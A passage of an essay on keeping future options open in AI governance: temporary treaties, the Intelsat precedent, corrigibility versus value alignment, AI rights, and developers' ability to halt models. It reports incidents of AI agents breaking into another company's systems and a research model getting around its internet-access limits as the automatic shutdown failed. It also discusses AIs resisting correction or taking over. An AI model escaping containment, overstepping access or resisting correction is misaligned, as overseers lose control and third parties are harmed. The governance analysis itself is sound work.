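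A slowdown also depends on rivals holding back. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that safety research needs time even if AI systems do most of it. But if the United States slowed down to allow that time, China might speed up to try to overtake it. Laws also cannot easily limit progress that comes from better software alone. MacAskill is somewhat hopeful because few leaders would want to risk their position in an economy that doubled every six months, and because each country would probably discover through spying if the other broke an agreement.

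He also argues that a country should prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of the whole pie. The expected share is the same, so the argument depends on the last slices mattering less than the first. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake might prefer the gamble.

Postponing claims on space is the easiest of the four to defend. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever captured most of it could outgrow everybody else without a war. A ban on large claims wouldn't need to start until it mattered, for example when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. People could lift the ban later, whereas they might never dislodge an owner who had fortified a star system. But a country that broke the ban would profit from everyone else's restraint.

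MacAskill traces the idea of temporary commitments to Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. A modern version might expire after 20 years, or after a set amount of computation. The choice could matter a great deal, because a 20-year law would hardly be temporary if the economy somehow kept doubling every six months and grew about a trillionfold in that time.

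Expiry dates affect good laws as well as bad ones. A guarantee of free elections might come up for renewal just when the government wants to drop it. Expiry dates are therefore most useful for rules on questions where nobody yet knows the right answer. MacAskill mentions AI rights and the use of space, and possibly the governance of a project to build AGI.

### The Intelsat precedent

MacAskill's historical example is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founders began with interim agreements, which entered into force on August 20, 1964, according to Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The United States had 60.1% of the votes, though important decisions required a supermajority, according to Forethought's *Intelsat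 as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The United States quickly got terms that favoured it, and in return agreed to negotiate definitive ones later. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. MacAskill says the temporary status of the first agreements helped bring other countries on board.

Intelsat shows that governments can build something important under temporary rules and then keep a promise to renegotiate them. It also shows that a temporary arrangement can settle much of what comes later. The definitive treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)*, gave the organisation the task of continuing the existing system "on a definitive basis". By then the network had global coverage, so starting again with a different design would have been expensive.

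AGI would be a harder case, because satellites did not make the United States so powerful that it could ignore its partners. Intelsat also later faced competition from domestic and regional satellites and then from fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001. An AGI project might have no competitors. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a design that borrows heavily from Intelsat and avoids locking in major decisions where possible, but the design would give the project a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice.

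Forethought also warns that, in a large enough intelligence explosion, the first AGI project could become a world government without anyone planning it, so it recommends explicitly interim rules. But when those rules expired, the leading country might be too powerful for its partners to insist on new ones. In that case R, the probability of regaining the earlier options, would be close to zero even though the treaty had an expiry date.

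The partners would therefore need bargaining power that lasted until the renegotiation. MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential or semi-essential parts of the chip supply chain, and suggests that democratic allies of the United States could build more data centres and chip factories. Such bargaining power might protect the expiry date better than any wording in the treaty, but only while AI development depended on those countries for chips.

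### Alignment research and rights for AIs

The options that alignment research preserves depend on what researchers are trying to build. MacAskill distinguishes value-aligned AI, which aims to do good, from corrigible AI, which lets people correct or stop it. A third approach, control, uses outside checks so that an AI could not do harm even if it tried. Corrigibility and control let people change their minds about a system after building it. An AI with good values that resisted correction would remove that option, even if it behaved well.

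But a corrigible AI leaves the choice to whoever gives it orders. A perfectly obedient system could serve a dictator as well as a parliament, so corrigibility needs safeguards against coups. Corrigibility also doesn't help once people have lost control. MacAskill thinks good values could still help then. An AI that cared somewhat about people might take over without violence and leave them to run a flourishing society on Earth while it used the resources beyond the solar system.

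For this reason he gives value alignment more weight than he would if he cared only about survival. He still wants work on the other approaches, and he accepts that value alignment may involve a serious trade-off with corrigibility. Corrigibility keeps an option open, while good values are more like insurance in case that option is lost. He would also like AI systems to have a good method of moral reflection rather than a fixed moral view, because a slightly mistaken method may correct its own errors, while a fixed view would tend to preserve them.

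Legal rights for AIs raise a different problem, since both granting and refusing them could become permanent. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, so leaving them without protection could be an enormous wrong if they can suffer. But if they received full political rights, they would soon have nearly all the votes, because software can copy itself much faster than people can have children. A permanent right to vote could therefore hand them political control. Refusal could last just as long, because people who profited from owning AIs would not want to stop, and MacAskill expects companies to train their systems not to ask for rights.

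He favours explicitly temporary decisions here too, but withdrawing rights from a conscious being could do it serious harm. A review date keeps legislators' options open by leaving the AIs' position insecure. A reasonable compromise would be to start with protections that give AIs no power over people, such as a ban on cruel treatment, and decide much later whether AIs can vote. Paying AIs for their work falls between these two. It could slow the intelligence explosion and give AIs less reason to rebel, but granting economic rights too early could make it easier for AIs to take control.

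### The arithmetic of a strong world government

The strong world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but make the future 5% less valuable. For Forethought, they devised a formula that separates the gain from the loss:

Net effect = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future without one. The letter x stands for the action and b for the baseline, in which nobody takes it. The first half of the formula is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of a catastrophe. The second half is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens.

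Suppose a future without the government is worth 100 if humanity survives, and bioterrorism is the only danger. Then P_b is 0.99, Pₓ is 1, K_b is 100 and Kₓ is 95:

Existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1

Trajectory impact = 1 × (95 − 100) = −5

Net effect = 1 − 5 = −4

The government is a mistake on these figures, and would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

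Survival is necessary for having options, but it doesn't show how many are left. If people gave up freedom and diversity to a government that guaranteed their survival, they could not recover what they had lost. On the narrow version of the argument, which equates option value with survival, such a government seems to keep every option open because people who survive can always choose extinction later.

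A temporary government might do better. Suppose people would dissolve it with probability R once they had better defences against engineered viruses, and that dissolving it would restore the whole 5%. If the loss in the meantime were negligible, the net effect would be 1 − 5(1 − R), which is positive when R is above 0.8. That threshold would be hard to meet, because a government strong enough to stop every terrorist group would also be well placed to extend its own mandate.

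MacAskill and Assadi point out another problem with valuing survival alone. If the only aim were for a civilisation of human origin to continue, that aim would give no reason to work on AI alignment, because AI systems that killed everyone could continue the civilisation themselves. No humans would be left to use the remaining options.

### Paying in advance for the ability to stop

People can choose a slowdown only if developers are able to stop. Acquiring that ability requires sacrifices and using it requires further ones, much as a financial option has a purchase price and an exercise price.

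In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards, on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models would require about 20% as much computing power as the monitored work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI said it would not charge customers for the monitoring, while Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

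A month later, on September 20, a research model got around the limits on its internet access, and the automatic shutdown failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. 罗 (2026), in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, a commentary for the Beijing News, adds that the team was confused for a time about whether to stop.

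OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. TechSpot reported that it planned to resume after validating its fixes and completing further tests. The company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems, quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

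OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central halt system that the company now has for every job in which a model produces output on its research computers. The system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. If the system fails, the output stops too, so a fault should cause an unnecessary pause rather than a runaway model. But the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide, and in September they were slow to act even though the alert came quickly.

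To illustrate the value of reliability with invented figures, suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of needing to stop a model that would otherwise do 100 units of harm, and that stopping it loses 20 units. A halt that works half the time is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × (100 − 20) = 2 units a year, before subtracting the cost of maintaining it. One that works 95% of the time is worth 3.8. If rivals would overtake anyone who stopped, so that stopping lost 90 units, even the reliable halt would be worth less than 0.5. A developer that ignored harm to outsiders might see no reason to pay for it.

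Competition can therefore make a working halt useless. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have safeguards in place once a model under development reaches a "Critical" level of capability, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. But AiNews quotes a clause in the 2025 version that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage of stopping for each of them. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the companies may find it hard to agree.

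Developers also have to know when to stop. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would rely partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own loss curve but warning that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

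The main drawback of a limit on loss is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the paper, reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which should make it stronger, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic prefers to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

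Outsiders would need to see such measurements before they could trust a shared limit. The evaluation group METR examined one of them, the acceleration of AI research, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. A rival deciding whether to pause would therefore have to trust much that it couldn't check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the public some figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power.

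Laws could go further. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that would give evaluators employee-like access and set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Without such a law, each company decides whether to stop its own models, and everyone else can only hope that it will. Being able to halt models in a laboratory also doesn't help a country whose tax offices and courts can no longer work without AI.

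### A partial ranking

Option value can rank some proposals on its own. If one proposal preserves every option that another does, and more, and is no worse in other ways, it is at least as good under whichever definition of catastrophe people come to accept. A renewable slowdown therefore usually beats an indefinite ban, because people can keep extending it if AI still looks too dangerous. Similarly, interim rules for an AGI project usually beat permanent ones. The exception is when people have good reason to bind their successors, such as an expectation that their successors will give in to temptation.

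Most pairs of proposals are harder to compare because each preserves options that the other doesn't. For example, safeguards against coups keep political choices open, while alignment research keeps technological ones open. The ranking then depends on how likely people think each definition of catastrophe is to be right.

The earlier example of three futures shows how the ranking can change with the credences. With the original credences, keeping self-rule and expansion open was worth 94, and keeping self-rule and guardianship open was worth 82. If the credences for the extinction, disempowerment and curtailed-potential views are instead 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first pair is worth 88 and the second 94. Keeping all three futures open is worth 100 in both cases, but few real policies keep everything open.

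Option value therefore gives a partial ranking, but it can do more than break ties. In the original handover example, where people were sure to learn the answer, it justified waiting even though an immediate handover had a positive expected value. When the chance of learning the answer was only one in five, quasi-option value fell from 40 to 8. A difference of 8 would seldom decide between proposals with very different effects on survival or freedom.

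These interventions can still be ranked roughly, as a matter of judgement. Safeguards against coups, a tested ability to halt AI and postponing claims on space come near the top, because each keeps many options open while giving up fairly little. Reauthorisation clauses rank as high where the right rule is unknown. A slowdown with an expiry date comes next, because the losses from delay grow every year. An indefinite ban, permanent political rights for AIs and a permanent world government come last.

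Alignment research is hard to rank. It preserves valuable options if it produces systems that people can correct, but much of the case for it is that it could prevent AI from killing everyone. A government with a limited budget might reasonably spend more on it than on any proposal near the top of the ranking, particularly since a treaty on space would need far less money than research into controlling AI.
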